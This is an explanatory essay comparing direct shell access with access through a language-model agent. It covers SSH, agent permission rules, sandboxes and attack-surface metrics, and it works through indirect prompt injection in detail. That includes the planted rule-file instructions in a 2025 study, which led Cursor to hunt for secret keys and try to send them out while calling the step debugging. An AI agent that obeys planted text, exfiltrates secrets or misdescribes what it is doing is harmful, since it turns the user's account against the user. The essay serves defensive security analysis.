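# When putting a language model between a user and a shell increases risk

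## Shells, remote access and agents that run commands

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. Server administrators have long used direct access, typing the exact commands themselves, either at the machine or over a network. More recently, they have also been able to use mediated access, in which they describe the job in ordinary language and a language model decides which commands to run.

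### The shell and the account

According to GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page of the manual for the widely used shell Bash, a shell is both a command interpreter and a programming language. A user can type one command and read the result, or save many commands in a file and run the file as a single command. The shell also expands commands before running them, for instance by replacing an asterisk with a list of matching file names, so even a user who types a command by hand does not spell out everything the computer will act on.

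A shell, like every other running program (or process), acts with the permissions of a user account. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether that account is allowed to. According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, each file has separate read, write and execute permissions for its owner, for a group of accounts and for everybody else, and the kernel applies the set that matches the process. For example, the owner of a payroll file might be able to read and change it, while the finance group can only read it and all other accounts have no access. On a traditional Unix system, the superuser, or root, bypasses all these checks.

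Howells's *Credentials in Linux* describes the kernel's permission check as a calculation with three inputs: who is acting, what they are acting on, and the action. The kernel looks for a rule that grants or denies that combination. The inputs don't include the reason for the command or who wrote it, so if a person and a language model issue the same deletion from the same account, the kernel allows both or denies both.

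### Logging in over SSH

SSH (Secure Shell) is the usual way to reach a shell on a remote machine. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) divides it into three layers, which correspond roughly to three stages of a login.

The server first proves its identity with a host key. The user's SSH program compares the public part of that key with a copy in its own database. On a first connection there may be no copy, so a common compromise is to accept the key unchecked, save it, and require the same key afterwards. Ylonen and Lonvick acknowledge that this leaves the first connection open to an impostor between the two machines.

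Then the user proves their identity, typically with a password or a key pair, where the user keeps the private key and the server stores the public key. The last layer carries the session. After a successful login, according to OpenBSD's *sshd* manual page, the OpenSSH server switches to the user's ordinary privileges, starts the user's shell, and passes text back and forth. By then SSH has established who is at each end and encrypted the traffic between them, but it does not ordinarily check the commands.

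An administrator can change that for a particular key. The OpenBSD manual describes an option that ties a key to one command, which the server runs regardless of what the user requested. The manual's example is a key that permits remote backups and nothing else.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps track of what has happened, plans a sequence of actions and changes its surroundings through tools. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes this possible by building the model's input and carrying out its requests. Anthropic's Claude Code, which works in a terminal, is a harness, and Anthropic describes Claude as "the model inside it". OpenAI's counterpart is Codex CLI.

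Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's product. With the permission check that Anthropic documents for Claude Code put in its place, it runs like this:

1. The user types a request, and the harness adds it to text it has already prepared.
2. The harness sends the model all of this text, which is the context.
3. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a command and report the output.
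4. The harness compares the tool call with its permission rules. It lets the call through, refuses it, or stops to ask the user.
5. If the call goes ahead, the harness runs the command, normally with the rights of the account that started the harness.
6. The harness appends the output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model, which produces another tool call or a reply.

The loop ends when the model replies without making another tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls before then.

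The user's request makes up only a small part of the context. Bolin explains that in Codex it comes after definitions of the available tools, instructions for the particular model, a description of the sandbox, any instructions from the user's own files, and a note of the current directory and shell. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a similar list, which includes file contents, command output and notes the model saved in earlier sessions. As the context fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may disappear. A user who began the session by asking the model to leave the database backups alone cannot be sure that it still has that instruction two hours later.

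Most of this machinery is deterministic software, which gives the same result for the same input. This includes assembling the context, matching a tool call against written rules, running the command, and the kernel's check of the account's permissions. The model interprets the request, chooses a command, interprets the output and judges whether the job is finished. Its text is sampled, so the same request can produce different commands on different days.

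A Claude Code user can write rules that allow, deny or ask about particular commands. The harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and acts on the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. A deny rule therefore blocks a matching command even if the model attempts it, whereas an instruction in the context such as "Never delete anything" only affects what the model attempts.

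In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees a permission prompt, a request to approve one command before it runs, whenever a rule calls for it. The prompt shows the command with a short description, and the user can answer yes, no, or yes without being asked again about commands of that kind. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, so step 4 also contains a model's judgement. Anthropic's defaults have moved toward auto mode. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a research preview, the default setting still prompted the user for every file write and shell command. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode.

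A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network and processes that a command can reach, whether or not anyone approved the command. Slides from a UT Austin course distinguish the sandbox ("What can it touch?") from the approval prompt ("When must it ask?"). Once a user turns on the sandbox in Claude Code, shell commands can by default write only within the working directory, read most of the computer, and contact only approved internet domains. According to Anthropic, the operating system applies the same limits to every program those commands start.

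### One request through both arrangements

Suppose a server's disk is nearly full, mostly with old logs and leftover build files. An administrator logs in over SSH with an ordinary account. She can clear the space herself, or she can start Claude Code in the same session, in Manual mode, and type "free up disk space on the server". The table shows the text that enters at each stage and the decisions that a person or software makes.

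| Stage | Direct access | Mediated access |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Text: her name, and a key or password. Decision: the SSH software accepts or rejects each side's identity. | The same. Starting the harness then adds text to the context: standing instructions, tool definitions, instruction files, saved notes. |
| Stating the task | No text; she knows what she wants. | Text: her request. Decision: the model settles on a meaning for it. |
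| Looking around | Text: the commands she types. Decision: she picks where to look. The output goes to her screen. | Decision: the model picks the commands, and the rules let them run. Text: the output enters the context. |
| Choosing what can go | Decision: she judges, from the output and from what she knows of the server. | Decision: the model judges, from the context. Text: any further files it opens. |
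| Deleting | Text: the exact command. Decisions: hers to run it, the kernel's to permit it. | Decisions: the model writes the command, a rule triggers a prompt, she approves or refuses, the sandbox (if on) and the kernel permit or block. |
| Stopping | Decision: she checks the free space and logs out. | Text: the result enters the context. Decision: the model proposes another command or reports that it has finished. |

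A lot happens in the right-hand column before the administrator has anything to approve. Anthropic lists commands that Claude Code treats as read-only and normally runs without a prompt, including the standard ones for listing files and measuring directory sizes. In Manual mode, a file search that also deletes what it finds does trigger a prompt. By then, the model has already decided which files are expendable, and the administrator is asked to approve that decision.

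Under mediated access, the output of those early commands, such as a file name or a line from a log, also becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next command, whereas under direct access a person reads it as information about the disk. Strangers write some of that output, since a web server's log, for example, records the addresses that visitors request. Indirect prompt injection exploits this. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker puts instructions into content that an agent will retrieve while working, and the model may take those instructions as part of its task.

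Putting a model between the user and the shell can change the risk even without an attacker. An administrator may know that the auditors want last year's logs, but if no file on the server mentions it, the model can learn it only from her, and she may not think to say so. The model could ask, but Anthropic notes that in Claude Code's auto mode, the harness nudges it to continue without asking clarifying questions. A model can also reduce risk, since it may open and check far more files than a hurried person would before deleting anything. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can reverse the edit, which a bare shell does not offer. The snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

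Kashyap and colleagues point out that the model's decisions take effect through system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The administrator's own commands take effect the same way, so if the old logs belong to root and her account has no rights over them, the deletion fails whether she or the model runs it. With the sandbox on, the model's command can fail where hers would have succeeded, because the logs lie outside the working directory. According to Anthropic, the model may then propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox, and by default that proposal goes back through the ordinary permission check.

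### Four roles for the model

In the disk-space example, the model is an operator, meaning that it writes commands and they run. Claude Code and Codex CLI both work this way. Anthropic describes what Claude Code can do as "Any command you could run", so the account's permissions are the limit unless someone has set a tighter one.

A language model acts as a gatekeeper when a user has no shell and can reach the machine only through the model. This depends on how an organisation sets up access, since the software can be the same either way. Anthropic lists the workplace chat service Slack among the interfaces to Claude Code, which all run the same underlying loop. If a company lets staff post requests in Slack but gives them no account on the machine where the commands run, the model is a gatekeeper for those staff.

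A reviewer can only block commands, not write them. Claude Code's auto mode has one, a classifier that checks another model's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the standard setting for most individual and team plans from August of that year. In principle, a reviewer could also check commands that a person types, which would keep direct access and add one more chance to stop a mistake.

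In the last role, the model can only call fixed operations from a list that somebody else wrote. Bolin describes a Codex configuration with both a shell tool, which accepts any command, and a weather tool, which accepts a latitude and a longitude. A server could similarly offer "clear the build cache" as a fixed operation. A confused or misled model could then clear the cache at a bad moment but could not delete the logs. This holds only if the operation itself is well built, because Codex does not sandbox tools that users add and leaves each one to enforce its own limits. The SSH key that permits only backups restricts access in much the same way without a model.

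The way to assess each role is to compare it with direct access by the same person and identify which risks the model adds and which it removes. The person must be the same because a careless administrator with root access is dangerous with or without the model. When the model is a gatekeeper, the person has no shell to begin with, so the fair comparison is with the account the organisation could have given them.

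## Who can cause a command to run, with and without a model

To compare direct access to a shell with access through a language model, it helps to list everyone and everything that can cause a harmful command to run in each case. Security researchers have long made such lists for ordinary software to describe its attack surface.

### Threat surface and risk

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing two versions of a system by counting the opportunities each gives an attacker, instead of the bugs in its code. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, made the idea exact, and a journal version followed from Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*. The 2007 definition of a system's attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

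- M is the set of entry and exit points, the parts of the program that take in data from outside or send data out.
- C is the set of channels through which an attacker can connect, such as a network port.
- I is the set of untrusted data items, meaning stored data, such as files, that both the program and an attacker can reach.

The set I matters most for what follows because it covers an attacker who never connects to the program and only writes to a file that the program reads later.

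A plain count of these items misleads, Manadhata and colleagues argue, because an attacker gains more from a part of the program that runs as root than from a part that runs as an ordinary user. They therefore give every item a ratio, der. It is the damage an attacker could do by using the item, divided by the effort of getting the access rights it requires. The size of the surface is then three sums, one for each set:

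⟨ Σ der(m) for m in M, Σ der(c) for c in C, Σ der(d) for d in I ⟩

Because the sums for channels and data stay separate, one mail server can have a smaller attack surface than another when measured by channels but a larger one by data.

The threat surface of a shell is the set of ways a person or an error can cause a harmful command to run. Unlike an attack surface, it includes honest mistakes and covers only harm caused by commands.

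Risk also depends on how often each path leads to harm and how bad the harm is. If path i leads to pᵢ incidents a year on average, and an incident on that path does harm hᵢ, the yearly risk is the sum of pᵢ × hᵢ over all paths. The attack surface determines which terms are in the sum but not how large they are. Manadhata and colleagues caution that a system with a large attack surface need not have many vulnerabilities, and their ratio does not depend on assumptions about attackers' skill or funding. Adding a path adds a term to the sum, but the same change may shrink other terms.

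### The paths under direct access

The simplest way to run commands on someone else's server is to log in as someone who is allowed to. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, most breaches begin with a stolen or guessed password, and more than 97% of attacks on accounts consist of trying passwords in bulk. Most of these attacks fail where a login also requires a second proof of identity, but many organisations lack this protection for the accounts that programs use. In 2024, the security company ESET reported that Ebury, malware that steals SSH passwords and keys from infected servers, had compromised almost 400,000 servers since 2009. Its operators used stolen credentials to get into more machines.

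A flaw in the server software can let in someone with no credential. In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed CVE-2024-6387, a timing error in the OpenSSH server that could let an outsider run code as root on many Linux systems without logging in. OpenSSH's developers had fixed the same error in 2006 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2020. Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to exploit it on its test machines, so the attack was slow and conspicuous. Attackers now exploit new flaws quickly. In a short guide to its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) notes that between November 2025 and May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added more than 110 flaws to its list of those under active attack, most within a week of disclosure.

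The people who write and package the server's software can also cause commands to run on it. The clearest case is xz, a compression library that the SSH server on some Linux distributions loads indirectly. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on xz for about two years, gained permission to publish releases, and in early 2024 released two versions containing a backdoor. On an affected server, anyone with a particular private key could run commands without an account. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the two versions had mainly reached test releases of the major distributions.

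An attacker can also trick a person into running a command. In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test that the visitor is human, and tells the visitor to fix the error or pass the test by pasting a line of text into a command window and running it. In 2025, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team established how an intruder first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). That figure covers only one team's cases. Microsoft's (2026) main findings for July 2025 to June 2026 still list people among the heavily exploited ways in, and name ClickFix alongside phishing and impersonation. *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan, 2026) describes a campaign that began with a fake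 human-verification test and ended with a reverse tunnel, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker that lets the attacker back in. ClickFix mostly hits personal computers, but an administrator's laptop often holds SSH keys.

Finally, a harmful command can run without an attacker. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, meant to clear a database directory on a standby server but cleared the one on the live server. The company lost about six hours of customers' data.

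### The paths that an operator adds

Suppose one of the people with access to the server now runs an agent on it under her own account, and the model issues the commands. The first new people who can cause a command to run are those who write what the agent reads. In March 2026, China's national computer emergency team issued an alert about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. The team warned that indirect prompt injection through web pages could cause the agent to leak sensitive information (CGTN, 2026).

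Manadhata and colleagues' metric uses a stored item's type to estimate how much damage an attacker can do with it, because the type limits what the attacker can put in it. For example, a file can carry executable code, but an entry in the Windows settings database cannot. That limit hardly applies when a language model reads the item and writes shell commands. An ordinary English sentence in a log, a bug report or a code comment can affect which command the model writes next, so an attacker can do almost as much damage with an item that was harmless to every earlier program on the server as with the whole account.

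Text can also cause a command to run long after it was written. Chu describes documents that alter an agent's long-term memory in one session and its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Microsoft's own attack team reports the same pattern, mainly through email, and finds that someone who can place content where an agent reads can often get it into the agent's memory. So a list of the people who can cause a command to run has to include those who wrote material from past sessions. In Microsoft's records from AI systems running on its Azure cloud, the insertion of malicious links made up 52% of observed attack activity, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions 16%, and abuse of tools and agents 12%. Many of those systems have no shell, so the figures show that attackers are interested in AI systems but are of little use for estimating how often a harmful command results.

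The model's own errors can also cause damage without an attacker, as GitLab's did. The model may misread the request or delete the wrong directory.

The harness and its plugins, which are add-ons that give an agent more tools or instructions, can also cause a command to run. In guidance on Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a plugin runs outside a sandbox with all of the user's permissions. Nothing verifies updates, so reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever code is in the author's online repository at that moment. One component can also call another, although the user agreed only to the installation as a whole.

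Plugin marketplaces guard against unverified updates by pinning each plugin to one exact, reviewed version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four of the most popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared intact, and that code would run with the user's permissions without the user clicking anything.

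Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as one line that compares what arrived with what the pin specifies. When Digital Matters checked each product in late September (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026), Claude Code had a fix from version 2.1.179 and Codex from 0.146.0, GitHub Copilot had no reported fix, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI for most users without fixing it. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a plugin marketplace and filter, but OpenAI's public changelog includes a matching repair.

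The model makes no decision in Plugin4Shell. The fault lay in the deterministic part of the harness, so even a model that never erred and never followed planted text would have given no protection. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers and argues, with a sketched proof, that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The attacker in Plugin4Shell is a trusted supplier, as Jia Tan was. Agents increase the number of suppliers, and the new ones have often had little vetting. In a case study of OpenClaw, Singapore's infocomm and media authority (IMDA) notes that security scans had flagged more than 800 add-ons on public marketplaces as malicious by February 2026.

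OpenClaw also shows how an agent can give attackers a new way to run commands. Its users send it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord or iMessage (Knowles, 2026, *OpenClaw AI assistant surge sparks major security fears*). If the agent can run commands on a server, anyone who gets into the user's chat account may be able to run them too, without an SSH key or a connection to the SSH server.

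Several governments have warned about how outsiders can gain access to OpenClaw. The Chinese alert called its default security settings relatively weak, according to TechNode (2026), and Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that many installations are directly reachable from the public internet. In Western Australia, WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws in versions before 2026.1.29 that allowed an outsider to hijack a developer's agent without any action by the developer. The state's security centre had no reports of the flaws being exploited on government networks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) lists weak access controls, unpatched flaws and malicious add-ons among the risks, and recommends that individuals run the agent under an account with minimal privileges.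 Much of this risk depends on configuration. An agent that takes requests only from a terminal on the server, in a session that someone opened over SSH, does not give outsiders this kind of access.

### Does the surface always grow?

The case that a model enlarges the threat surface fits into a few lines:

1. The paths that exist under direct access stay open when someone adds a model.
2. The model adds new inputs that affect which commands run.
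3. The model itself closes none of the old paths.
4. So the new surface contains the whole of the old one, and more.

If adding the model leaves open every path to a harmful command that exists under direct access, and also adds at least one new input that can lead to such a command, then there are more paths with the model than without it. This reasoning is valid, so any doubt has to be about the two premises. Chu similarly concludes that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot enlarges the attack surface. But a chatbot cannot run commands, so the comparison with a person at a shell needs a separate argument.

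Adding a model usually leaves the existing ways to run a command open. An administrator who installs Claude Code on a server still has her key, the SSH server still accepts connections, and the same packages still come from the same maintainers. An attack can also use both an existing path and a model. Microsoft's guide describes malware called s1ngularity that, once on a developer's machine, used the AI command-line tools already installed there to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

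The first premise is false when the model is a gatekeeper, as when a company's support staff can reach a server only through a model in Slack. A thief with one of their passwords can talk to the model but gets no command line. A ClickFix page that tells staff to paste something into a terminal on the server also fails, because they have no such terminal. The premise remains true for the administrators who maintain the machine and need some way into it, and a backdoor like the one in xz would work as before. The protection comes from taking away the staff's shell, which the company could do equally well by giving them a web page with a few buttons.

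The usual objection to the second premise is that people also act on misleading text, and that strangers' text influenced commands long before language models were involved. ClickFix depends on this, as does developers' older habit of fetching a script from the internet and running it immediately, which *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) compares with the new agents.

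I think this objection narrows the premise without refuting it.

The administrator can still fall for a fake error message after she installs the agent, and the agent's reading adds to hers. The agent may also open hundreds of files and pages in one task without anyone deciding that a particular page deserves trust. The objection is stronger where the agent reads in her place. If she stops looking at bug reports because the agent handles them, the agent replaces her as the reader who can be fooled, and the change in risk depends on which of them an attacker fools more often. That depends on the size of pᵢ, which the list of paths does not give.

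Even an agent that reads nothing by outsiders adds something, namely its own errors and the suppliers of the model and harness.

One objection to the third premise is that a model may refuse a malicious request, or notice that a command would delete the wrong directory. If it refuses nine times in ten, the path is less likely to end in harm, but it still exists, and a user who has kept her shell can type the command herself. This benefit should be counted when calculating risk. The one exception is an administrator who stops typing commands altogether. She can no longer mistype one, which closes a path, but the model's mistakes open another. Neither surface then contains the other, so comparing them by set inclusion doesn't show which is larger. The argument also needs changes before it applies to a model that only reviews commands and doesn't write them.

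The attack surface therefore grows, without further assumptions, when someone adds a model operator to a server where people still use their shells. If the model replaces the shell, the net effect depends on both the paths it closes and the paths it opens.

### Three key holders and an issue tracker

Take a server that three people can log in to with SSH keys. Under direct access, the parties who can cause a harmful command to run are the three key holders and four open-ended groups:

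- anyone who obtains one of their credentials
- anyone who can exploit a flaw in the server software
- the developers and packagers of the software on the server
- anyone who can trick a key holder into running something

That makes seven entries. Now one key holder sets up an agent under her own account. It reads the project's public issue tracker, a website where anyone with a free account can report a bug, and it works on fixes without asking her to approve each command. Four more groups join the list:

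- everyone who can post on the tracker
- the authors of anything else the agent reads along the way, such as pages that a bug report links to
- the company that supplies the model
- the developers of the harness and its plugins

Adding the model raises the number of parties who can cause a command to run from seven to eleven. If the user also lets the agent take orders by chat, anyone who gets into her chat account is a twelfth. The model's own mistakes can also cause a command to run, but they aren't counted as a party. In every case, only three people have the authority to order a command.

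The entries overlap, so the count is of limited use. A stranger who posts on the tracker could already have tried to trick a key holder who reads it, so the agent may not add anyone to the list. Before, the stranger had to persuade a key holder to run something, but now it can be enough for the agent to read the post and act on it. In Manadhata and colleagues' terms, the effort has dropped to opening a free account, while the potential damage is still whatever the key holder's account can do.

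A larger surface can still carry less risk. The figures in the table are illustrative, not measurements. Each cell is the chance of an incident in a year multiplied by its harm, where a harm of 100 means losing everything on the server. The agent uses the same account as the key holder, so it has no advantage from tighter permissions, and it takes over four-fifths of the key holder's work.

| Path (illustrative figures) | Direct access | With the agent |
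|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed credential | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 2% × 100 = 2.0 |
| Flaw in the server software | 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 | 0.5% × 100 = 0.5 |
| Compromised supply chain | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 |
| Key holder tricked into running a command | 1% × 100 = 1.0 | 1% × 100 = 1.0 |
| Key holder's own mistake | 20% × 20 = 4.0 | 4% × 20 = 0.8 |
| Model's own mistake | none | 6% × 20 = 1.2 |
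| Text planted in the tracker or elsewhere | none | 1% × 100 = 1.0 |
| Model supplier, harness or plugins | none | 0.2% × 100 = 0.2 |
| Total | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The agent adds three rows, but the total still falls because the contribution from mistakes in the work it took over drops from 3.2 when humans did it to 1.2 with the model. This reduction of 2.0 is larger than the 1.2 that the new attack paths add.

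Small changes in these estimates reverse the result. If the model made mistakes as often as the key holders did on the same work, its row would be 16% × 20 = 3.2 and the total 8.8. Even if the model keeps its lower rate of mistakes, the agent is riskier if the yearly chance of a successful attack through planted text exceeds 1.8%. On a public tracker, where an attacker can try as often as he likes with almost no effort, that chance is the hardest figure to estimate and the one the comparison depends on most.

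## Instructions planted in what the model reads

Whether the agent made the example server more or less risky depended mostly on a guess at the yearly chance that text planted on the public issue tracker would lead the agent to run a harmful command. Researchers and AI companies have since measured how often such attacks succeed against particular models. Success rates have fallen a lot since 2025, but they still depend heavily on where the agent encounters the planted text and how many tries the attacker gets.

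### How a sentence comes to work as a command

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the administrator's request, the files the agent opens and the output of its commands. The harness adds markers to show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but the markers are tokens too. In training, the model learns to give more weight to the user's text, but the way it computes the next token doesn't prevent a sentence in a log file from having the same effect as a sentence from the administrator.

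The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. A good bug report contains steps for reproducing the fault, and an agent that refused to follow them would be useless for fixing bugs. A project's installation notes also contain steps the agent may need to follow. The agent needs to follow the instructions that serve the user's task and disregard the rest, which takes judgement about what the user wants.

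Databases once had a similar problem. A website that looks up customers by name might build its query in SQL, the usual language for databases, by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed SQL instead of a name, the database could run it. In the worst cases, an attacker could read or change a whole database through one form field. This attack is called SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C writes that it has been around for nearly 30 years.

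Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's input, such as a name to look for, and the database determines which operation to perform from that query alone. It then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value, so the protection covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. David C notes that SQL injection is now rare on websites.

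Shells have the same weakness and a similar fix. If a script puts a file name into a command without quoting it, the shell may run part of the name as a command. Correct quoting prevents this. So a stranger's text can also become a command when a user works in the shell directly, but only through a bug that a programmer can find and fix. When a model operates the shell, this can happen even if all the software works as its developers intended.

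### From Hardy's compiler to the "inherently confusable" model

The general fault is older than SQL injection or language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident on a commercial time-sharing system. The system's operators had let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. That directory also held the customers' billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

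Hardy's compiler had authority from both its operators and the user who ran it, and it could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy favoured a system of capabilities, in which a user hands over the right to write to a file along with its name. A user who lacked that right for the billing file could then no longer get the compiler to write to it just by giving its name.

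An agent on the example server is a deputy of the same kind. It uses the key holder's account, and a stranger's bug report can suggest an action that only the key holder has the right to take. If the model follows the suggestion, the kernel makes its usual check of the account, the file and the action, and allows it. Unlike Hardy's user, the stranger doesn't need an account on the machine.

David C uses this comparison to argue that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, starting from the claim that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. Hardy's case supports that claim, because the compiler's programmers knew exactly where the user's file name came in and could have checked the user's rights at that point.

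The next premise is that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. This describes the mechanism correctly, but a model can still learn to treat the two differently even though its architecture doesn't separate them. People have no separate channel for instructions either, and a secretary can usually open the boss's mail without following every request in it.

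The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that countermeasures make an attack harder without ruling it out. Developers can try to detect injection attempts, train models to put the developer's instructions ahead of anything in the data that looks like an instruction, or mark outside text as data. In David C's view, these measures fall short because all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. A filter for known bad phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. The premise is plausible because training adjusts a model's behaviour on examples and gives no guarantee about text unlike any of them, whereas a parameterised query gives a guarantee about all text.

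David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Developers are therefore advised to assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit that damage with ordinary software. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor place for a language model. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. On the example server, anyone can post on the tracker, so the agent would have to lose its shell whenever it read a bug report. This would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing most of the work the key holder wanted.

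AI companies can answer that training and screening have cut the success rate of these attacks to a small fraction of what it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one of the larger drops. In OpenAI's own tests with an automated attacker, the share of indirect injections that the model failed to resist fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. If rates keep falling like this, planted text could become less of a danger to a server than an administrator who pastes a command from a fake error page.

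This answer is about how likely an attack is to succeed, while David C's argument is about whether anyone can make it impossible, so they can both be right. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The practical disagreement is over whether a low success rate is low enough. A similarly low rate of honest mistakes would often be acceptable, but an attacker can search for the few texts that work and reuse them on every agent built on the same model. Ignoring all planted instructions also doesn't protect a model from planted text that contains no instruction but misstates a fact.

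### The early demonstrations

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was the person typing into a chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the instructions are planted in content the model reads, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it on the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built. Hidden text on a web page could, for example, make Bing Chat try to trick the user into revealing personal details. The paper sorted such attacks into types but did not measure how often they would work. Few systems at the time could run commands on the user's machine.

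By 2025, coding assistants could run shell commands. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of whether planted text could make these assistants run an attacker's commands. The test covered two popular coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with underlying models that included Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers planted their instructions in coding rule files, text files in which developers tell the assistant how to write code for a project, for instance how to name files or which libraries to use. Developers often download such files from public collections, and the researchers took theirs from one with more than 33,000 stars on GitHub. They paired each file with a small, popular open-source project of a matching kind and inserted attack texts into the rule files. They derived the 314 different texts from an open-source set of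 tests for security software. The attacks covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do once they reach a computer, including stealing credentials and sending data out. The researchers then gave the assistant an ordinary programming task and used software to compare the commands it ran with the attacker's, allowing for differences in wording and ignoring harmless setup steps.

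The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time, depending on the editor and the model. In one demonstration, Cursor searched the project for secret keys and tried to send them to an outside server. Its output beforehand had described this as debugging, the reason given in the planted text. That text was plainly worded and undisguised, so a developer who read the file closely could have spotted it.

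Two features of the design raise these rates. Liu and colleagues assumed that the developer had let the assistant run commands without asking, which they describe as common practice, so no permission prompt could interrupt an attack. They also used a rule file, which the assistant is supposed to obey, so the model was following real instructions that a stranger had partly written, rather than mistaking data for instructions. A model gives less weight to a sentence in a log or a web page. The results therefore show what happened in 2025 when a developer adopted all of a stranger's instructions and let the assistant act on them unsupervised. They are a poor estimate for an agent that comes across a planted sentence in a bug report today.

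### Rates for the models of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows it doing about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported there. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists the handling of pasted text among the model's differences from Opus 5.

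The weakness matters for server work because administrators often paste error messages, log lines and customer emails into their prompts. The harness marks pasted text as part of the user's message, which gives a model trained to trust the user over everything else a reason to trust that text too. When the agent opens the log file itself, the same lines are marked as tool output, so the model at least has a sign that the user did not write them. With this model, it may therefore be safer to give the agent the name of a file than to paste its contents.

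For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, OpenAI commissioned an outside test as well as running its own. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests to hijack agents and keeps a selection of the attacks as a benchmark. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' goals included stealing or destroying data and taking over the system. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks on Astra succeeded, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested version of Astra had OpenAI's safeguards on.

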